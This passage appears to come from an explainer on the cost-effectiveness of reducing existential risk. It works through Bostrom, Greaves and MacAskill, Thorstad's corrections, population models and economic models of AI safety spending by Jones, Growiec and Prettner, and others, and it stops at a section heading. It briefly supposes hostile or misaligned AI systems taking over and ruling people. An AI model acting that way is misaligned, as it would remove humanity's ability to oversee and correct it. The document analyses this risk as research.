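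On these figures, reducing existential risk by a full basis point would save a trillion lives in expectation. If that reduction cost $3 billion, each life saved would cost 0.3 cents.

Bostrom calls 10^16 lives the most conservative of his estimates. Another, which assumes that future minds mostly run on computers, gives 10^52. He calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. His inputs actually give 10^30, but the error doesn't change his conclusion. He proposes as a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could consistently follow this kind of reasoning.

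In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply the argument to particular programmes. They use three figures for the expected number of future lives. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century. The middle figure, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the solar system. They regard their main figure, 10^24, as a minimum for any reasonable view, because a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with people would by itself add 10^32. Pessimistic assumptions change the expected number much less, since a 50% chance of no future at all only halves it.

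The table gives their estimates of the lives saved by each $100. They put malaria nets at 0.025 lives per $100.

| Programme | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

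The AI row assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard evidence for numbers like these, but consider them very cautious. On these assumptions, lowering the risk by one basis point costs $10 billion, so $3 billion would lower it by 0.3 basis points. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, this would prevent 240,000 expected deaths at $12,500 each, and spending the same money on malaria nets would save more than twice as many people. Counting 10^14 future lives, it would save 3 billion lives in expectation, at $1 each.

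### Risk in later centuries

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones. But he argues that calculations like these overstate how many future lives a programme can save, and he makes three corrections.

The first concerns the period over which the risk is measured. Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. If the risk in each century is r, then over N centuries:

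cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the risk per century, r, must be below about 2 in a million. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many people worried about existential risk accept for this century. A seemingly tiny reduction in total risk over a billion years can therefore require enormous reductions in every century, and nobody alive today can control the risk in most of those centuries.

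The second correction is for background risk. If a programme prevents one catastrophe, another may still end humanity soon afterwards. With a constant total risk of r per century, the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected number of future centuries is:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ... = (1 − r) / r

At 20% that is 0.8 / 0.2, or four centuries. At 1% it is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999.

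Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by 1% of itself, from 20% to 19.8%, and leaves later risks alone. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect five centuries in all, this one included:

without the programme: 0.800 × 5 = 4.00 centuries

with the programme: 0.802 × 5 = 4.01 centuries

The programme gains a hundredth of a century, or one year. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, that adds 10 billion life-years. Since the programme reduces risk by 20 basis points, each basis point is worth 500 million life-years. This is about 20 times the 26 million from counting only people now alive, but 1/200,000 of what Bostrom's figures imply.

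Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that a relative cut of f in this century's total risk is worth f centuries in this model, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. An absolute cut of f is worth f/r centuries, where r is the total risk, so cutting risk by one basis point is worth 20 times as much when the total is 1% as when it is 20%. If the risk never falls, a higher total makes each basis point less valuable because there is less of a future to save, although people often cite high estimates of total risk as a reason to spend more on reducing it. A constant risk of 20% per century has the same effect as discounting the future at about 0.22% a year.

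In the AI example, spending $3 billion reduces the risk by 0.3 basis points on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. Without the correction, that would save 3 billion expected lives at $1 each. At a constant 20% risk, it would save 1.5 million at $2,000 each, which is still two and a half times as cost-effective as malaria nets at $5,000 per life.

### The biosecurity estimate recalculated

Thorstad applies both corrections to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion health programme, which they originally priced at between $0.125 and $1,600 per life-year. Write b for the extinction risk from pandemics per century and r for the total risk from all sources. The programme cuts b by 1%. If it did so in every future century, the gain would be:

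10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b)) life-years

If it did so only in this century, which is the period the $250 billion pays for, the gain would be:

10^12 × 0.01b / r life-years

Dividing $250 billion by the second expression gives a cost per life-year of $25 × r / b. The table applies his method to each of the original risk estimates. For natural pandemics, it uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 0.05% instead of the 0.5% in his own table.

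| Risk estimate | Cut in every century, 20% total risk | Cut this century only, 20% total risk | Cut this century only, 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | $50 | $250 | $25 (pandemic risk capped at 1%) |
| Survey, natural pandemic | $2,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Power law, terrorism | $7,100 | $36,000 | $1,800 |
| Power law, war | $20,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Laboratory, high | $12,500 | $62,500 | $3,100 |
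| Laboratory, low | $625,000 | $3.1 million | $156,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for good global health programmes is about $100 per life-year. Only the survey estimate for engineered pandemics ever meets it.

The cost per life-year depends on b / r, the share of all existential risk that comes from pandemics, and not on the absolute risk. On Ord's odds, engineered pandemics make up a fifth of the total, so the programme costs $125 per life-year, slightly more than the benchmark. On the superforecasters' odds, the share is about 1% and the cost is $2,500. The cost is also high partly because the programme is broad. A targeted project that achieved the same cut in risk for $2.5 billion would cost $1.25 per life-year on Ord's odds.

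AI safety does much better in this model, and the dispute over its odds matters less. Suppose again that other donors spend $5 billion over five years and a new donor adds $3 billion. Past research counts as another $2.25 billion, so the new donation raises cumulative spending from $7.25 billion to $10.25 billion, which is half a doubling. If each doubling removes 5% of AI risk, the donation removes about 2.5% of it. AI accounts for 60% of total risk on Ord's odds and 38% on the superforecasters', so the gain is 0.015 or 0.0095 of a century. The cost is therefore 20 or 32 cents per life-year, compared with about $83 for malaria nets.

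On the superforecasters' odds, this spending is barely more cost-effective than bed nets if only people alive now count. It is about 260 times more cost-effective if later generations also count, because a low total risk means a long future. But this result depends on the unmeasured 5% figure and the assumption that the extra spending does no harm.

### Falling populations

Thorstad's third correction concerns how many people there will be in each century. If n_i is the number of lives in century i, the expected number of future lives is:

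(1 − r) × n_1 + (1 − r)² × n_2 + (1 − r)³ × n_3 + ...

Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future people from how many a planet or galaxy could support. Demographers instead ask how many children people are likely to have. The world average has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most rich countries are well below two. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would then save at most 3 million future lives in expectation, compared with a trillion on Bostrom's estimate.

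Some groups still have large families and might eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Technology might raise birth rates by making it easier to have and raise children, but birth rates fell even as washing machines and fertility treatment spread.

These are good reasons not to count on a recovery, but the projection has to hold for thousands of years. Even a 1% chance that the population stays at 10 billion for a million years adds 10^12 expected lives before allowing for other risks, over 30 times as many as in the projection. But if the population does keep shrinking by default, raising the birth rate might increase the number of future people as much as preventing extinction would.

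Settling space would also take time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, reducing extinction risk beats global health spending if later risk is below 1.34% per century. If each colony instead grows for a thousand years before it sends ships to a star five light-years away, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold falls to 0.145% per century.

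### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation which learns to control its own technology might pass through a time of perils into lasting safety. If that is right, getting through this century could be worth far more than a constant risk implies. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries and then drops to s. According to *High risk, low reward*, cutting this century's risk by a relative f is worth, in centuries:

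f × (1 − (1 − r)^N) + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (1 − s) / s

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and cannot exceed f. The second is the added chance of reaching safety times the length of the safe future. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% relative cut when r is 20%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
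|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the danger never ends, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries, so a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one can multiply the cut's value by 1,600. Both conditions are needed. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend a lot on surviving it. If the danger lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, so they might as well spend the money on enjoying the time they have.

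Other ways of arriving at a large value work less well if the risk is 20% per century. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10% is worth 0.56 times the value of the present century. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century.

One reason to expect the danger to end is that humanity may learn from experience. Ord and Sagan thought that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, and that institutions could catch up. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would cut risk a thousandfold. He thinks reducing risk would be at most 20 times as important to a world government as to a country with 5% of the world's population, because the world government would represent at most 20 times as many people. But a government with 20 times the motive might cut the risk by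 more than a factor of 20, for instance by ending an arms race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should devote a growing share of their resources to safety. In his economic model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the largest threats come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since equipment that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

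Space settlement would protect humanity from a supervolcano or an asteroid, but these natural risks are a small part of total existential risk. A hostile AI or an engineered pathogen could follow people to Mars. The distances between stars might slow such threats enough for other settlements to prepare, but settling other star systems would take many thousands of years.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by giving one authority the means to control every other threat. He says the question is too complicated for a single paper. This is a serious omission, because many people who see AI as the largest risk also expect it to change what humanity can do about other risks. His objections show that nobody has established that the time of perils will end soon, but they do not show that a safe future is extremely unlikely.

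### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, argues that preventing a catastrophe can be very valuable even if a safe future is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce its risk to almost nothing, and a 10% chance that it would survive long enough to do so after avoiding one catastrophe. Preventing that catastrophe would then be 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, but the original value was so large that dividing it by 100 hardly matters.

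The reply is right about the arithmetic, and it doesn't need a future of 10^52 people. Take a donor who is 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% per century for ever, and gives a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. A basis point is worth 0.0005 centuries in the first case and 0.8 in the second:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0085 centuries, or 8.5 billion life-years

A 1% chance of a safe future thus makes the basis point of risk reduction 17 times as valuable. The safe future would contribute less to that value than the dangerous one only if the donor put the probability of safety below about 1 in 1,600, and Thorstad's arguments don't justify that much confidence that the future will be dangerous.

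The next table shows how much risk $3 billion has to remove to match malaria nets at $83 per life-year. The second row assumes that each future person lives 80 years.

| Assumption | Life-years per basis point | Break-even for $3 billion, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 26 million | 1.4 |
| 30 billion more births, no other risk | 270 million | 0.14 |
| 10 billion people, 20% risk per century for ever | 500 million | 0.07 |
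| The same, with a 1% chance of safety after two centuries | 8.5 billion | 0.004 |
| 10 billion people, certain safety after two centuries | 800 billion | 0.00005 |
| Bostrom's billion years, no other risk | 100 trillion | 0.0000004 |

Even at a constant 20% risk, spending on existential risk reduction is more cost-effective than bed nets if it costs less than about $41 billion per basis point. Cotra's upper limit of $20 billion is well below this threshold, although it was five times too expensive when only people now alive counted. A long safe future matters most for very expensive programmes. Matheny's asteroid defence, at $4 trillion per basis point, is more cost-effective than nets only if the chance of reaching safety after two centuries is at least 6%.

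One commenter objected that the reply changes the argument donors are asked to accept. They now have to believe that a dangerous technology could, if handled well, remove almost all other risks. Anyone who doubts that AI will become so powerful has less reason to agree. Another commenter noted that very large promised payoffs are usually less likely to arrive. According to the reply, this objection holds only if the probability falls as fast as the payoff grows, and nobody should be certain that it does.

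The reply goes too far in arguing that any non-zero chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value of survival infinite. A commenter pointed out that such a chance exists whatever one does, so every option has infinite expected value, and buying malaria nets would rank equal to preventing extinction.

A long future also multiplies the harm from a project that backfires. If lowering the risk by a basis point saves 8.5 billion life-years, raising it by a basis point loses just as many, so the size of the future doesn't help decide whether a project does good on balance. Thorstad adds that if three overlooked factors could change the results by orders of magnitude, there are probably others nobody has noticed.

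### Catastrophes that humanity survives

People who count future generations usually conclude that preventing extinction matters far more than preventing smaller disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild. His argument assumes that the population would recover.

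Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test that assumption against the models economists use to explain birth rates. They compare disasters by what they call the long-term value ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of present and future lives lost / share of current lives lost

For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If half of humanity dies but the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero. If the population stays half as large for the rest of history, the ratio is 1 again.

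In the model that goes back to Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, so they can afford more children, and the population returns to its old level. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population loss is permanent.

In a third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a shortage of workers raises wages. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also increase the income parents give up to spend time raising them. When Alexandrie and Eden run this model with standard values, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%. Larger losses grow over time, and the ratio is highest, above 1, for a disaster that kills about 35% of humanity.

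A war would also destroy factories and houses. If it killed half the people and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages would not change, so people in the economic models would have no reason to have more children, and the population would stay at half its former size.

This could change which programmes a donor funds. In the earlier example, $3 billion of diplomacy and inspections cut the risk of full-scale nuclear war by five basis points, but cut existential risk by 0.1 basis points. If such a war killed 5 billion of 8 billion people and the population never recovered, preventing it would save 62.5% as many future lives as preventing extinction. The programme would then be worth as much as cutting extinction risk by about three basis points, at a cost of roughly $1 billion per basis point instead of $30 billion.

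Alexandrie and Eden's comparison of costs is less reliable. They assume governments already divide their spending to do the most good for people now alive, so that the last dollar spent on each threat does as much short-term good as the last dollar spent on any other. The tiny budget of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests otherwise. A donor should use the actual cost of reducing each risk, which the nuclear example is meant to estimate.

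Alexandrie and Eden also imagine saving a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and investing another $40,000 so that capital per person doesn't fall. If this raises the population permanently and there are 10^24 future lives, each $100 saves 275 billion of them. That is over 1,000 times as many as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for pandemic spending, but about a quarter of their estimate for AI spending. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, since today's economics of family size would have to hold indefinitely.

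Using 10^24 here raises a further problem, because a population that large probably requires people or digital minds to spread through space until they run short of resources. Malthus's model would then apply again, and the survivors of a disaster would eventually make up the loss. The more a donor relies on a vast future in space, the stronger the reason to concentrate on preventing extinction. Someone who expects a modest future on Earth has more reason to fund work on preventing catastrophes that humanity would survive.

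### People who may never exist

Some philosophers deny that preventing future lives is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and it can't be worse for people who never exist. On this view, extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but the break-even point for $3 billion goes back up to 1.4 basis points.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that some catastrophes would leave a large population alive. An AI system with bad goals, or a dictator who used AI to stay in power forever, might rule over enormous numbers of people or conscious machines. Preventing this would improve future lives rather than add more of them. Their reply also works for someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, because a long-lasting civilisation would exist either way.

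People who hold the strictest person-affecting views still disagree, because a different future would contain different individuals and nobody in particular would be better off. Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who will be born, yet governments clearly have reason to protect future people from warming. This is a strong answer, but it applies to only part of what $3 billion might fund. It supports work against permanent dictatorship or AI takeover, while the case for asteroid defence and most biosecurity would have to rest on preventing deaths among people now alive or averting a lasting collapse.

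Several other views also support a large value. Average utilitarianism, for example, judges the world by how well lives go on average. According to work by Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, cited by Alexandrie and Eden, this view gives much the same advice as adding up everyone's welfare, provided there are enough people elsewhere whom the decision doesn't affect. But discounting future welfare merely because it comes later defeats the argument, even at a modest rate. Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, though in one survey of economists who specialise in the subject, only 38% agreed with a zero rate.

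### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. Many people who normally choose the option with the higher average refuse this gamble. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a vast payoff outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Greaves and MacAskill count the objection to fanaticism among the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

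Their main answer comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a donor starting with a guaranteed benefit and considering a series of changes. Each change lowers the probability of success very slightly and makes the prize much larger. Each looks like an improvement, but a donor who accepts enough of them ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Someone who rejects that last gamble but ranks the options consistently must refuse one of the changes, which means turning down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid an arbitrarily small loss of probability. Both the refusal and the last gamble are hard to accept.

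Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the chance of making a difference is not very small for a large budget. On their cautious figures for AI, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and spending $3 billion has about a 1 in 33,000 chance. By comparison, cyclists wear helmets on a 35-mile ride because of a risk of about one in a million. A person who gives $10,000 might have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and they concede that the objection to relying on very small chances is stronger in that case.

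This answers only half of the objection, because the number of future lives is uncertain too. An estimate of 10^18 lives can rest on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, and the donor's 1 in 33,000 chance must then be multiplied by that one in a billion. A donor who refuses to act on such remote possibilities can leave space settlement and digital minds out of the calculation. With 10 billion people on Earth and a constant 20% risk, the cautious AI programme still saves a life for $2,000, less than half of what it costs to save one with malaria nets. On the same assumptions, finding the remaining large asteroids would cost over $6 billion per life, so the case for that programme does depend on counting the remote possibilities.

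## Economic models of the right amount to spend

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still be too large, as Ord warned about Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package. If the first $100 billion removed nine of its ten basis points, for example, the other $300 billion would buy a single basis point worth $64.6 billion. A programme can also be too small, if the next dollar would still return far more than a dollar. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of risk reduction:

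value of a basis point × basis points removed by the next dollar = $1

The doubling rule for AI safety can be used to estimate the best cumulative spending, for example. If reducing risk by one basis point is worth $19 billion (the cautious American value for a reduction spread over a century), the best total is about $900 billion using Ord's odds and $43 billion using the superforecasters'. These totals assume that the rule's 5% cut in risk per doubling holds for between four and nine doublings.

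### Jones's starting point

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same condition to AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP (the country's yearly output) by cutting back economic activity in response to Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Jones argues that a similar sacrifice to reduce AI risk might therefore be reasonable.

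The comparison is loose. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans despite the precautions, so the 0.3% mostly describes deaths that the sacrifice failed to prevent. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

His other starting point is the value of a statistical life, which he takes to be $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the average American produces in a year. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 is spread over that period, which makes it roughly 5–10% of income a year. Spending that much is justified only if it removes the whole risk.

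### The model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it. The best x satisfies:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

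The left side is what the last dollar would be worth as consumption. The right side is the extra chance of survival that it buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life, in years of consumption

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for the elasticity, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). Multiplying these gives 1.8%. The doubling rule implies a higher elasticity, about 0.07, but both elasticities are guesses.

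For the full model he needs a curve that links spending to risk. He assumes that some of the risk will remain whatever people spend, and that each further sum removes the same fraction of the rest. With G for total spending, measured in years of GDP, his formula amounts to:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

In the baseline, the starting risk (δ₀) is 1%, and half of it can be removed (φ = 0.5). Spending one year's GDP removes half of that removable part (ξ = 0.5), which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025. People have ten years to spend before the danger arrives.

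The baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this changes when one assumption changes at a time. The last two columns, which are not in Jones's paper, give the yearly spending times the number of years, and the reduction in risk times the value of a life.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Cost per American over the whole period | Value of the risk removed |
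|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | $106,000 | $43,000 |
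| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | $72,000 | $22,000 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | $173,000 | $38,000 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% | $251,000 | $132,000 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, dividing any one of the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending by five reduces the best share to zero.

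These simulations leave out future generations. Jones adds them by assuming that people care about one future population the size of today's, and that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival. The average optimal share rises to 18.4%, and the fraction of runs in which spending nothing is optimal falls to 15%. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% has a similar effect.

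### A check on the baseline

In every row of the table, the spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Jones values removing the whole 1% risk at $100,000 per person, but in the baseline each American pays $134,000 to remove a third of it.

The cause seems to be that Jones credits ten years of spending with lowering the risk but weighs the benefit against the consumption lost in only one year. Treating the 15.8% as a single payment does not solve the problem, because it would cost each American about $13,000 and, on his curve, reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, worth $5,000.

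If the model counts the cost of all ten years of spending, the best budget in Jones's baseline, which assumes a 1% risk, is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 2.4%. The best share of GDP to spend is 1% at a risk of 2.6%, about 8% at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. If the model also counts one future generation, the best share at the original 1% risk is about 2.7%. By a rough recalculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only about 15% of Jones's main simulations, compared with the 67% he reports.

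Jones's conclusion therefore holds for people who accept the surveyed researchers' median of 5% or more and agree with his other inputs, but not for people who put the risk at 1%, even though he presents 1% as a conservative assumption that most people could accept. He later published the study as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with the same main claims in its abstract.

He told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". That claim is more modest than 15.8%, and it could be right for reasons that his curve doesn't include.

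### Objections from other economists

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questioned most of its inputs. He pointed out that Covid-19 killed identifiable people and that the cost of staying at home was fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He thought climate change might be a better comparison, and put American spending on preventing it at 0.6–1.2% of GDP. That range includes Jones's 1%, but climate spending pays for things like power stations and insulation, whose effect on emissions engineers can measure.

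Lashkari also doubted the survey, because people tend to give too much weight to vivid dangers and their answers depend on how the question is framed. He quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who complained that many of the survey's questions are written from the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk.

A more basic difficulty is that Jones treats AI progress as given and safety as something to buy separately. Most of the safety measures leading researchers have proposed would also affect how companies develop AI, so part of their cost is lost growth, which doesn't appear in any budget. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans goes further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. If he is right, a research budget of any size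 would achieve little.

Lashkari suggested two changes to the model. One is to assume that people distrust the probabilities and choose the budget that does best under the worst plausible ones. This would raise spending if they are unsure how large the risk is, but lower it if they are unsure whether safety research works. The other is to let people revise the budget, which the model has them choose only once. A government could start small, learn about the danger and adjust.

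In *Existential AI risk*, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) examines what governments actually pay to avoid extinction. She assumes that the yearly risk of an asteroid destroying the United States is 2.4 in a million and guesses that American planetary defence has halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 expected lives for $3 billion, or roughly $750,000 per life. This is a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses for people ten years from now. She concludes that Jones may be right about what society should spend, but that actual spending on existential risk is far lower.

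About 40% of the yearly risk in her estimate comes from "city-killer" asteroids that hit the United States, and one of those would not kill every American. Leaving them out raises her figure to $1.2 million per life. The figure also depends heavily on the guess that the programme halved the risk. If the programme averts only 5% of the damage from larger asteroids, as Newberry assumed for the surveys, the figure with city-killers still excluded is $12 million, close to what agencies normally use. Asteroid budgets are therefore weak evidence that people place a low value on preventing extinction.

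Chevalier's point about who pays is stronger. Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending, and a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that contribute nothing. Asteroid defence also protects everyone, and the United States and Europe pay for nearly all of it. With AI, other countries could also gain by moving ahead while the United States holds back, which would undo some of the reduction in risk.

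### The price of certain safety

Growiec and Prettner ask a different question: how much would humanity pay to make advanced AI completely safe? They imagine a planner who acts for everyone and wants the largest possible total, over all future time, of:

e^(−ρt) × u(C) × M

C is consumption at time t, M is the probability that humanity is still alive at t, and ρ is the discount rate. In the main scenarios, AI takes over economic decisions and growth rises to as much as 30% a year. If the AI has the wrong goals, humanity dies out, either at once or later.

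Whether the planner would build such a system at all depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner who values each doubling of consumption equally would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. If the value of consumption levels off somewhat faster, as Growiec and Prettner think most evidence on individuals suggests, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance.

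To find what safety is worth, they assume that nobody can stop AI, and calculate the share of consumption that the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger. They do this for the planner who welcomes each doubling equally, since the more cautious planner would give up almost everything. For a probability p of immediate extinction, the share works out to:

1 − e^(−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ))

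Here g is the growth rate and C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. With a 10% risk, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption.

The published results fit this formula only if C₀ is about 47,000, which would mean an average American could survive on about a dollar a year. Assuming a more realistic $500 a year lowers the 87.5% to about 77%. The change makes more difference when the risk is low, but the planner still pays a great deal.

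Their most quoted result is that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at very low estimates of the risk. They use a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, and associate these numbers with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is negligible. If subsistence is set at $500 a year, the lowest of these results falls from 12% to 6% of consumption.

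The 10% result also applies only after AI has taken over, when the risk is about 2%. The paper cites an estimate for LeCun of below 0.01%, and in its illustration of his view, the overall risk is that low because AI has only a 0.5% chance of ever taking over. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay about 25% of consumption to avoid the 2% risk, but only roughly 0.14% after accounting for the 0.5% chance of a takeover. That is far less than 10%, though it is still around $100 billion a year worldwide, far more than anyone spends.

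The model calculates what it would be worth to move from a dangerous world to a perfectly safe one. It contains no link between spending and risk, so neither figure is an optimal budget. The 87.5% figure supports the view that safety is worth a great deal, but Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. That conclusion also requires evidence that additional research would reduce the risk.

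### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when society faces several threats, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one alone would be. For example, a planner who gave up 87.5% of consumption to prevent an AI disaster would have little left to spend on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

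Suppose there are three possible catastrophes, each of which would permanently reduce consumption. Society would give up as much as 20% of its consumption to prevent any one of them, and preventing it would cost 18%, so each project is worth doing on its own. The next table shows the total if people have a standard degree of risk aversion.

| Catastrophes prevented | Most that society would pay | What it costs | Net effect, as a change in consumption |
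|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 18% | +2.5% |
| Two | 33.3% | 32.8% | +0.9% |
| Three | 42.9% | 44.9% | −3.5% |

Society should prevent one catastrophe and accept the risk of the other two. Preventing all three is worse than preventing none. With fewer disasters ahead, people expect to be richer, so protecting future consumption is worth less to them. Paying for earlier projects also leaves them poorer now, so each further sacrifice hurts more. If the projects differed, society would have to compare combinations of them, because the project that looks best alone might not belong in the best combination.

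The 2015 model covers only lost consumption. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes That Kill* extends it to deaths. Extinction risk adds an opposing effect, because removing one risk makes removing another more valuable. Suppose humanity faces two independent 20% risks of extinction. Removing one raises the chance of survival by 16 percentage points, from 64% to 80%. Removing the other then adds 20 points, because no other risk remains that could cancel the gain. Thorstad's results depend on the same effect.

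For a government considering budgets as large as Jones's, both effects matter, so it can't calculate the best budget for each threat separately and add them up.

### Three billion dollars against the optimum

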